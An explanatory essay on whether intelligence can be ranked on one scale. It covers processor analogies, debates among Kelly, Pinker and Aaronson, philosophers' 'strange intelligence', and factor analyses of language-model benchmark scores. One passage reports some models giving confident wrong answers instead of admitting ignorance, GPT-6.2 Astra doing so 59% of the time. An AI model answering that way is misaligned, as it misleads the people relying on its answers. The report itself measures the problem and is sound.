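Intel's index was also a single number, but somebody had to choose how much each test counted. Integer tests made up 67% of the score, floating-point tests 8%, and graphics and video the rest. Those weights were probably reasonable for office work, but an engineer running simulations would have wanted different ones and might have bought a different chip.

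### People as processors from one series

In *SRG 4*, the October 2014 thread for the fourth week of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, one participant used processors to explain why a single measure of intelligence might work for people and fail for machines. People have roughly the same mental hardware, so they are like chips from one series, and one number may be enough to rank them. An AI has different hardware. The participant expected a neural network that works by matching patterns to be about as slow and unreliable at mental arithmetic as a person, but expected a floating-point unit to make it orders of magnitude better at arithmetic.

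The floating-point unit wouldn't make the network better at something like comforting a friend. Chatbots already do something similar when they pass a long multiplication to a calculator program. The participant concluded that measuring such varied systems would take many numbers.

Comparing intelligence to processor speed somewhat oversimplifies how people differ. If they differed only in clock speed, someone who was twice as fast as a classmate at French would also be twice as fast at mathematics, and the correlations between school subjects would be close to 1. Spearman's correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 before he corrected them. They were lower partly because tests are inaccurate, but also because people differ in what they have practised and what interests them.

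Another participant pointed out that even enormous general intelligence doesn't make someone the best at everything. If someone were as far above John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, as very clever people are above the average, they could perhaps overtake the leading expert in any one field after enough study. They couldn't do so in every field, because they wouldn't have time to learn everything or room to remember it.

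The literal clock speed of an AI's chips isn't much help either. A modern AI chip completes about a billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times per second. But Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that it is misleading to infer from this that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than people.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

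The best-known popular attack on the single scale is *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) by Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. Kelly objects that technical people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses near the high end and room above them for something far more intelligent. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that could do this. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways.

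Kelly thinks the mistake resembles the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Cockroaches and bacteria come from three billion years of successful reproduction, as we do, so they are equally evolved. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, just as engineers invented fixed wings with propellers, which no bird has. He would call these kinds of thinking different from ours, and he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

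Even if intelligence has many dimensions, some comparisons are still clear. A parrot and an octopus may be impossible to rank, but a parrot beats a clam at almost any mental task. Likewise, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning for a machine that outperformed people at everything they do.

Kelly doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs adequately but none very well. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group can outdo any human body, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

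Chip designers face trade-offs. Space used for floating-point hardware isn't available for anything else, so two chips of the same size will probably have different strengths. But this argument applies only to designs with the same resources. An ordinary phone, which has many other uses, now does floating-point arithmetic faster than the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer designed almost entirely for that task. A generalist with more resources can beat a specialist with fewer, and a data centre can use far more power than the human brain, which has to run on about 20 watts.

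*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, accepts that no mind can solve every problem, that progress may not be exponential, and that brains may always be the most efficient way to think exactly as humans do. But it doubts that humans are anywhere near the best possible compromise. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants while living in small groups, so much of what the brain does would be useless to a machine, which could give it up for something better. Human abilities also tend to rise together, which is odd if improving one usually damages another.

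The post's most useful suggestion is to count only the relevant abilities. A squirrel's memory for acorns, for example, gives it no power over people. If the worry is that a machine might get its way against human opposition, only the skills that help it predict and change the world matter, and a fairly short list of those might be enough. The post acknowledges that nobody knows very well which skills belong on the list. Persuasion probably does, but it's harder to say how much it would help against a forewarned opponent.

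### Pinker, Aaronson and a faster Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and a reply by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Pinker argued that "general intelligence" means nothing when applied to machines. He accepted g as a statistic, but compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

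Pinker prefers to define intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, whether a basketball tactic is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and on the rules it is playing under. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and predicts that there will be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

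Horsepower is a good comparison for general intelligence because a number can be real and useful without being a mechanism. Among family cars, more horsepower usually means quicker acceleration. But a tractor and a sports car can both have 300 horsepower, and only the tractor can pull a plough through wet clay. Horsepower is a good way to compare vehicles only when they have roughly the same design, and the same is true of clock speed for processors.

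Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, so he gave an example. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster, so that a year of thought takes about nine hours. It could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron if necessary. Given what physicists knew in 1904, the AI would find special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, within hours, and general relativity, which he finished in 1915, a few days later. Thousands of copies of this AI and of similar versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all talking to one another, would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson concluded that because this would plainly count as superintelligence, whether anyone can build superintelligence is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

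Pinker was not persuaded, writing that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas and that in the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would make such pronouncements in seconds instead of years. Speed also helps less when the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, searching a thousand times faster only covers theories about ten bits longer in the same time. Faster-thinking scientists would also still have to wait for experiments.

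Aaronson thought the objection about searching didn't apply to the example, and this seems right. Einstein didn't go through theories one by one, and the simulation would use whatever shortcuts he used. The objection about waiting is better, because it implies that science isn't limited by processor speed.

The faster Einstein is like a chip from the same series with a higher clock speed. It has Einstein's architecture, so it does at least as well as he did on every task limited by thinking time, including the ones he was bad at. If a computer can simulate a brain at all, this shows that a mind could be clearly better than the best human minds. It doesn't show that a machine with a different architecture can be ranked on the same scale. Aaronson doesn't expect future AI to work by copying people, and Pinker noted that current AI wasn't heading that way.

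The two argued again a month later, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. The writer Sarah Constantin had asked why Pinker, who defends g for humans, wouldn't extend the scale beyond the human range. Pinker replied that g measures differences among people, within the narrow range they occupy, and is probably a sign of how healthy and efficient their brains are. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars, or the total score in a pentathlon. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system too, but nobody learns from that how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle".

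He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when short programs could already remember strings of digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask what AlphaGo's IQ was.

Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Everyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength in one body, and engineers have built machines that do each of these, but he argued that the idea of a "superpower" does not help explain how any of them work. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a diary and doing difficult sums, and asks why anybody would expect one "superpower" to cover such different jobs. The question would have been sensible at the time, but a single device now does all of them.

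Aaronson also saw no reason to think that the human brain is close to the physical limit. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply restricted its size, and natural selection did not favor the ability to understand algebraic number theory.

Pinker's forecast of separate gadgets for different jobs has not held up well. He observed in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show off the program. People now use one language model for both, as well as for programming and mathematics. But a general-purpose computer also does thousands of jobs, and it can be faster than a rival at some and slower at others. The success of general models is therefore stronger evidence against separate gadgets than for a single scale of intelligence.

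### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on strange intelligence

Two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, have made the most careful version of the case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call their target the linear model, on which all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The usual story of progress from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence assumes such a line. They add that a curve showing exponential growth needs something on its vertical axis, so without a linear ordering it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially. (Several separate abilities could still grow exponentially together, as in the example with training and programming skill.)

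They ask the reader to imagine dividing all mental work into types of task, giving each type a weight, and combining a system's results into one score. One such model, X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Another, Y, is about as plausible but gives the same system a very different score, and no fact about the world makes X right and Y wrong.

Using people as the standard doesn't help much, in their view, because human minds, like all minds, have blind spots. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they quickly lose skills and facts. Apes presumably have some general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling". Human success also depends on the environment. Nearly all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, much as an autonomous car would fail in a chess tournament.

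The philosophers call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some things with mistakes that few people would make. A mind can be familiar in how it behaves, in how it works inside, or both. Turing's game tests only behavior, and only in conversation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will now get it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs don't understand what they are labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. Nobody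 thinks that people lack general intelligence because they misjudge the lengths of two lines, however silly the error might look to a creature that could see the lines properly.

If intelligence is not like processor speed, a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and a brilliant result on an IQ test doesn't show that it has it. Someone who took the linear model of intelligence literally would expect a system that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle to be far below us in everything.

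The argument about Model X and Model Y has the same limit as Majumdar's about distributions of tasks, because the choice of weights matters much less when one system is ahead almost everywhere. No plausible weights would put a chess engine above an adult human for breadth of ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, writing that chess programs and autonomous cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so they aren't committed to the view that all comparisons are arbitrary.

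They also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated, so part of the dispute is about evidence. On human abilities, they rely on Howard Gardner, who thought that different intellectual skills are only weakly correlated. Spearman's figures, and most of those psychologists have collected since, suggest that these skills are fairly well correlated.

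### Intelligence as a bundle, like strength

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses these correlations to compare intelligence to physical strength. It treats every ordinary concept as a bundle of useful correlations. On this view, people should give up the word "strength" if arm strength turns out to have nothing to do with grip strength and neither helps in a fight. That isn't the case, and verbal and mathematical test scores are correlated almost as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, so he thinks the word "intelligence" is worth keeping too.

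Alexander acknowledges that the shorthand has limits. Mike Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger in the ring and lose to him in the gym, and the word "stronger" is too imprecise to rank them objectively. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test, which is higher than about 99% of people score but probably lower than some professors at the nearest university would. Alexander thinks it's fair to find that score surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

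But his two correlations come from people, and the critics' point is about architecture. Abilities can correlate perfectly within each kind of system and still correlate poorly when the kinds are mixed. An example is a set of six chips, three built like processor A, at 2, 3 and 4 GHz, and three built like processor B at the same speeds.

| Chip | Integer operations (billions per second) | Floating-point operations (billions per second) |
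|---|---|---|
| A-type, 2 GHz | 2 | 0.10 |
| A-type, 3 GHz | 3 | 0.15 |
| A-type, 4 GHz | 4 | 0.20 |
| B-type, 2 GHz | 2 | 2 |
| B-type, 3 GHz | 3 | 3 |
| B-type, 4 GHz | 4 | 4 |

The two speeds have a correlation of exactly 1 among the A-type chips and among the B-type chips, but only about 0.28 across all six chips. Someone who had tested only B-type chips would be sure that a fast chip is fast at everything, and would be badly wrong about an A-type chip.

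Alexander has evidence from outside our species. Humans do better than chimpanzees on both halves of the SAT, chimpanzees do better than cows at most mental tasks, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. He attributes the pattern mainly to brain or network size. But human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, and OpenAI's models are a single family, so these look like comparisons within a series, or between neighbouring ones. Comparing a language model with a person is more like comparing A with B.

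He also mentions exceptions. Birds navigate superbly by instinct, and their skill has little to do with the size of their brains.

Alexander's second argument is that treating intelligence as one thing has been good engineering advice. For years, he writes, sophisticated researchers mocked the idea. They compared it to believing that you could build a car by packing enough horsepower under the bonnet, without thinking about pistons or spark plugs. They expected linguists and vision scientists to build understanding into machines piece by piece. Then OpenAI trained ever larger general networks on ever more data, and that worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this the bitter lesson. The speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek had said earlier that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

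This counts heavily against Pinker's gadgets. It counts less against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because a method that improves a system at almost everything can still improve it much more at some things than at others. This method produced the language models of 2026, which can prove theorems that most mathematicians can't, but are worse than experienced researchers at choosing what to investigate.

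The two sides disagree more about vocabulary than about predictions. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* predicts that a big enough network will be smarter than humans in many ways, though maybe not in every way, since humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and machine architectures differ. Both could be right, since chimpanzees have kept some strengths even though humans decide what happens to their forests.

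## Whether one general ability exists

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale depends partly on whether different abilities rise together. If they do, one number can summarize a mind's abilities without losing much information. Psychologists have studied this question in people for over a century, and AI researchers have recently begun to apply the same statistical methods to language models.

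### How psychologists extract g

A psychologist who wants to measure g gives many people the same set of tests and works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. She then looks for the weighted average of the tests that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this average the first principal component, and each person's value on it is an estimate of their g. (Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.)

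The size of this component depends on the strength of the correlations. Variance is the standard measure of how much people's scores differ. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component explains this share of the total variance:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Ten unrelated tests give 10%, no more than any one test would account for alone. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%.

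Krakauer says g usually explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. With ten tests, that corresponds to an average correlation between tests of about 0.33 to 0.56. Spearman's six rankings from the preparatory school give a higher figure, about 68%, probably because his measures had more in common than the tests in a modern set. These figures leave about a third to 60% of the variance unexplained, so two people with the same g can be good at quite different things.

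There is good evidence that g isn't an accident of which tests psychologists choose. When researchers extracted it from several independently assembled sets of tests, the results correlated at more than 0.95. g also predicts how well people do at school and at work, and to some extent how healthy they are.

### Correlations without a common cause

Spearman guessed that a "mental energy" causes the correlations. Later psychologists have suggested fast or efficient nerve cells, or a particular network of brain regions. But the same correlations can appear without any single cause.

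The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a single general ability. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, such as particular facts and habits, so that being good at one is unrelated to being good at another. Each test draws on a random 500 of them. Two tests then share about 250 elements, so they correlate at 250/500 = 0.5, and the first principal component of ten such tests accounts for 55% of the variance, which is typical of real tests. In this imaginary population, g is only a count of how many elements a person happens to be good at.

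Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns mathematics from books. In a simplified version, a person has two abilities, and each ends up at its own starting talent plus 0.3 times the other's final level. If the starting talents are unrelated, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55.

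According to process overlap theory, a more recent proposal, most tests use some of the same mental processes, such as controlling attention, but no single process is used in all of them.

All of these theories fit the table of correlations, so the table can't show which is right. If one mechanism causes g, an engineer could improve every ability at once by improving that mechanism. If Thomson was right, no such mechanism exists, and the engineer would have to improve hundreds of small things. Under mutualism, an improvement in one ability would spread to the others after a delay.

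### Pigeons and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers should pay little attention to g, because it describes differences among people. He compares them to someone trying to build the first flying machine, who should ask how birds stay up at all rather than whether the speeds and turning circles of individual pigeons share a common factor, a "Fly-Q". All pigeons have wings, so wings can't explain why one pigeon flies better than another, and a careful study of Fly-Q might miss them and conclude that flight depends on a good diet.

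Similarly, nearly every adult has language, so a study of adults' test scores can't show how much their other abilities depend on it. Yudkowsky thinks the main evidence for a shared core, the gap between people and chimpanzees, is much more informative than test scores. He grants that g is some evidence too, since IQ probably wouldn't exist if general intelligence didn't.

Yudkowsky is right about what g leaves out. But the two species differ in several ways, as the rival explanation from language shows, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a single cause either. His own hypothesis allows for several causes, since he expects some unknown number of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones and extra brain tissue.

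His hypothesis does require that tasks which look different involve much of the same mental work. He gives the example of an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The work is almost identical, so the only way to get such an AI is to add something that stops it from driving red cars. At the other extreme, a machine can play noughts and crosses perfectly without being able to do anything else. Some experts wrongly expected that playing Go at a superhuman level would need general intelligence.

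Most pairs of abilities lie somewhere in between, and people who disagree about general intelligence often disagree about where they lie. For example, one person thinks a superhuman engineer would be close to understanding human psychology, while another thinks it could remain hopeless at it for years.

### When AI models take the tests

Researchers look for g in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, as the tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing. On the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82. Among the 19 models that had scores for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science,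 the first component explained 90% of the variance, far more than g explains in people.

Some of this correlation arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, just as twelve-year-olds beat six-year-olds. Any two tests will therefore correlate if the models are far enough apart in age. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the trend linked to release date and also compared models from the same short period.

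| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after subtracting the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

He had complete scores for only four later models, on four of the benchmarks, and the figure for those models was 64%. He attributes the fall to developers specialising. At first they all made similar networks bigger, but then they began to develop models that reason at length before answering, models trained for programming and models that use tools.

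The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With seven models in a group, one unusual model could cause much of the drop from 92% to 77%. The 64% is also very weak evidence. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on those four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, that would happen much more often. He acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor.

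Krakauer also found that after he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models trade one skill for another, but the method would produce almost the same average anyway. His first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25. Individual correlations may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated (0.59), which suggests that they have something extra in common.

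The Epoch Capabilities Index merges 41 benchmarks into one scale by comparing models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Such an index makes sense only if one dimension captures most of the differences between models. Epoch AI checked this in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, when the index had 39 benchmarks. The first principal component explained about half of the variance and gave positive weight to everything from graduate science to programming.

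The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch calls it a "deep" world if models improve at everything together because their abilities share a core, and a "contingent" world if they do so because companies pay for progress on every ability at once. Scores would look much the same in both. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on programming agents without its models also becoming exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later models, though the gap in mathematics was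 narrowing. In a purely deep world, it's hard to see why one company's models would be lopsided in the same direction for years.

In a larger study, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much a single number can predict. Across 96 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts twice) and twelve benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variance. Zhu then hid the models' scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. For benchmarks based on paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a profile of three numbers explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

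In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) studied 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores available for about a quarter of the model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough to predict scores they had hidden, with a typical error of 4.6 points out of 100. Adding a third number made the predictions worse. The first number is overall strength, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it. The second separates models that lean towards programming and long documents from models that lean towards competition mathematics and searching the web.

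Results this strong are hard to reconcile with the view that AI abilities are a loose collection of unrelated skills. But the results depend on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis works only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people. It points out that one analysis of language models found three factors and another found one. Benchmarks are also mostly short written tasks that a computer can mark. If they all left out a skill, such as learning a job over several months, no analysis of benchmark scores could show that it was separate.

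### Models that guess and models that don't

Knowing when to say "I don't know" is one skill that does not track the others. In autumn 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asked models difficult factual questions. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance 59% of the time, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

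These were two of the strongest models available. Carbon ranked first on the firm's overall index when it came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Yet a weaker model can do well on this measure too. In March, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the overall index, compared with 57 for the leaders, but set a record for not making things up. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one only about one time in five.

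Someone who believes in a single general ability could reply that guessing is a habit. A student who has learned that blank answers score nothing will guess, however clever she is, and developers may have trained models similarly. That is probably part of the explanation, but the habit matters a lot to anyone who relies on the answers, and a model's overall score doesn't reveal it. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, the five benchmarks that counted least towards overall strength included one for safety and one for sticking to the facts in a document.

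Zvi makes a similar complaint about the same OpenAI model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

### No free lunch

Even if one general ability exists, it might be a poor thing to build, because a mind that can do everything may have to do each thing badly. The no free lunch theorems seem to support this. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no method of searching for solutions beats any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A similar result holds for prediction.

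Suppose someone sees three swans, each either black or white, and has to predict the colour of the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four swans. One rule is to predict whichever colour has been more common so far, and another is to predict the rarer one. Whatever colours the first three swans were, the fourth is white in one possible sequence and black in another. Each rule is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, and tossing a coin does equally well on average. If all the sequences are equally likely, seeing the first three swans doesn't help to predict the fourth.

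The usual reply is that not all sequences are equally likely. White swans tend to have white offspring, so predicting the more common colour works well. The theorems average over every possible world, and nearly all possible worlds are noise. For a long random string of 0s and 1s, the chance that any given method could shorten it by ten or more digits is less than 1 in 500. No mind could learn anything in a world like that, so doing badly there is no disadvantage.

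In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong calls the theorems uninteresting because an intelligence only needs to perform well in most of the environments that might matter, not in every environment. But he asks whether a stricter theorem might be true, under which a generalist would do far worse than a specialist even in realistic environments.

### Specialisation as the goal

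Some researchers think that generalists are at a disadvantage in practice. Goldfeder, Wyder, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is the wrong goal because even humans aren't general. They say people can do only what evolution prepared them for, and seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since computers beat him easily and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that does.

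Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected on social media that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

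They are right about the tiny fraction, but it's an odd reason to give up the word "general". A general store is called general because it stocks many kinds of thing, though not everything, while a shoe shop stocks mainly shoes.

Their argument about resources is better. A system with a fixed amount of computing power will usually do better at a task if it uses all of that power on it than if it divides the power among many tasks. Training a network on several tasks can even make it worse at each, a problem researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers worked only on that. They conclude that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

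Whether that follows depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that learning a skill takes 100 units of effort, and that 80 of them go on things every skill needs, such as understanding instructions. Training ten specialists in one skill each takes 1,000 units, while training one generalist in all ten takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. If the skills had nothing in common, the generalist would take 1,000 units too. A specialist trained for 280 units on one skill would probably still beat the generalist at it. But the generalist is the better choice for somebody who needs all ten jobs done and doesn't need the best possible result at any of them.

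This is Epoch's question about the deep and contingent worlds in another form. The more the abilities share, the cheaper generality is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also keep more generality than their title suggests. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. A machine with this capacity would satisfy most definitions of AGI. They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, and object mainly to his use of the word "general". They don't specify what makes a task useful, so somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

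### Armstrong's three minds

Armstrong's post includes a small model of how specialists could come out ahead. Minds in this model have three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored up to 100. A mind's power is the three scores multiplied together. He asks the reader to imagine that these three minds are equally hard to build:

| | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
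| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Extreme specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, since a score near zero in any ability keeps the product low. If every point took the same effort to build, the best way to divide 30 points would be 10, 10 and 10, which gives a power of 1,000, while 20, 5 and 5 gives only 500. The extreme specialist wins because Armstrong assumes that the effort needed to build a 30-point generalist could instead build a specialist with 110 points, 100 of them in social ability. With 5s in the other two abilities, the specialist's power is 25 times its social score, so it beats the generalist only if that score is above 40. If the same effort produced a social score of 35, the generalist would win by 1,000 to 875.

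Armstrong offers some reasons why combining abilities in one system might be difficult. High social intelligence might not be hard to build but might depend on a delicate balance that adding spatial ability would upset. Or it might be easier for a system to improve itself within one narrow field.

The model also depends on an assumption about how well specialists combine. If a social specialist and a spatial one combined easily, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000, and the best plan would be to build specialists and connect them. Armstrong therefore supposes that they combine badly and score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist has alone. He describes these assumptions as not impossible, and he remains convinced that general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry.

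Companies and universities combine specialists and achieve far more than any individual could, but they also lose a lot to misunderstandings and office politics. AI agents that can read each other's full notes might lose less.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied with an argument from evolution. If specialists are so much more efficient, animals with specialised minds should have filled every niche long ago. Instead, humans became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced any creature specialised for either job. He thought the best explanation was that a good way to be competent in one field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise.

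Armstrong answered that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that people get much of their power from building on what earlier generations learned. Perhaps a little understanding and planning helps a lot, and adding more wouldn't help much. Another reader doubted this, because the benefits of intelligence seem to continue up to von Neumann's level, and it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped just above it.

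Evolution is weaker evidence about chemical engineering than Dai suggests. Natural selection can't prepare an animal for a job that doesn't exist yet, so the lack of specialised chemical engineers is little evidence of how hard they would be to build. The argument works better for old jobs such as hunting, building and finding one's way. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine specialists at these, and humans, who are generalists, have overtaken many of them within a few thousand years.

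### Generality in degrees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, start from this last fact. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their ancestors neither flew nor swam to such depths. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that human minds have a versatility that falcons and whales lack.

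They don't claim that it is unlimited, since no person can learn to play chess as well as the best programs. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and illustrate this with game-playing machines. Deep Blue's methods were good for chess and little else. AlphaGo was built for Go, but a variant of its algorithm went on to break records at chess and play Atari video games well, though it still couldn't have fetched milk from a shop.

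In this example, though, engineers trained a separate network for each game. The learning method was general, but each player it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue. A language model is general in a stronger sense, because the same trained network writes letters, proves theorems and makes forecasts.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that generality is best judged by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, then the turns to the grocery store and to her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places neither of them has visited, avoid a traffic jam, or help plan the streets of another town.

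They admit they can't turn this into a formula, since nobody has a mature theory of generality. But people knew that some objects were hotter than others long before thermometers existed.

Researchers can also measure breadth without a theory of what produces it. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One aims for the best average result across the three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" that would explain success at every sport, but never finds it because the sports make incompatible demands.

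The third engineer fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the demands are incompatible, so the story can't show that real abilities lack a common source. It does show that the first engineer can succeed without knowing whether abilities have a common source, though she still has to decide how much each sport counts, as with any weighted score.

Beth's disadvantage on Alice's usual routes may not matter much either. She could write down the turns for any trip she makes often and drive it as quickly as Alice does. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a general intelligence might be mainly a skill for acquiring skills, which produces a specialised module for each new field. Such a mind wouldn't have to be better than every specialist, because it could build the ones it needed, much as people who can't dive like a falcon build aircraft.

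## Whether a smarter system can emulate a less intelligent mind

Two processors that clock speed can't rank can still run each other's programs. People who believe in a single scale of intelligence can use this fact to answer their critics. Minds may have different architectures, they can say, but a smart enough mind can run a copy of any less intelligent one, so it never has to lose to it. The argument has five steps:

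1. A mind is a computation, meaning a procedure that turns information from the senses and memory into thoughts and actions by definite steps.
2. A universal system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. A system that is smarter than some mind is universal, so it can carry out that mind's computation.
4. It will then get the same results as that mind.
5. It can therefore do whatever that mind can do, and the difference in architecture doesn't matter.

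The argument doesn't need a list of abilities or weights, which caused much trouble for the formal definitions. But it doesn't account for how long the emulation takes.

### Universality and what it costs

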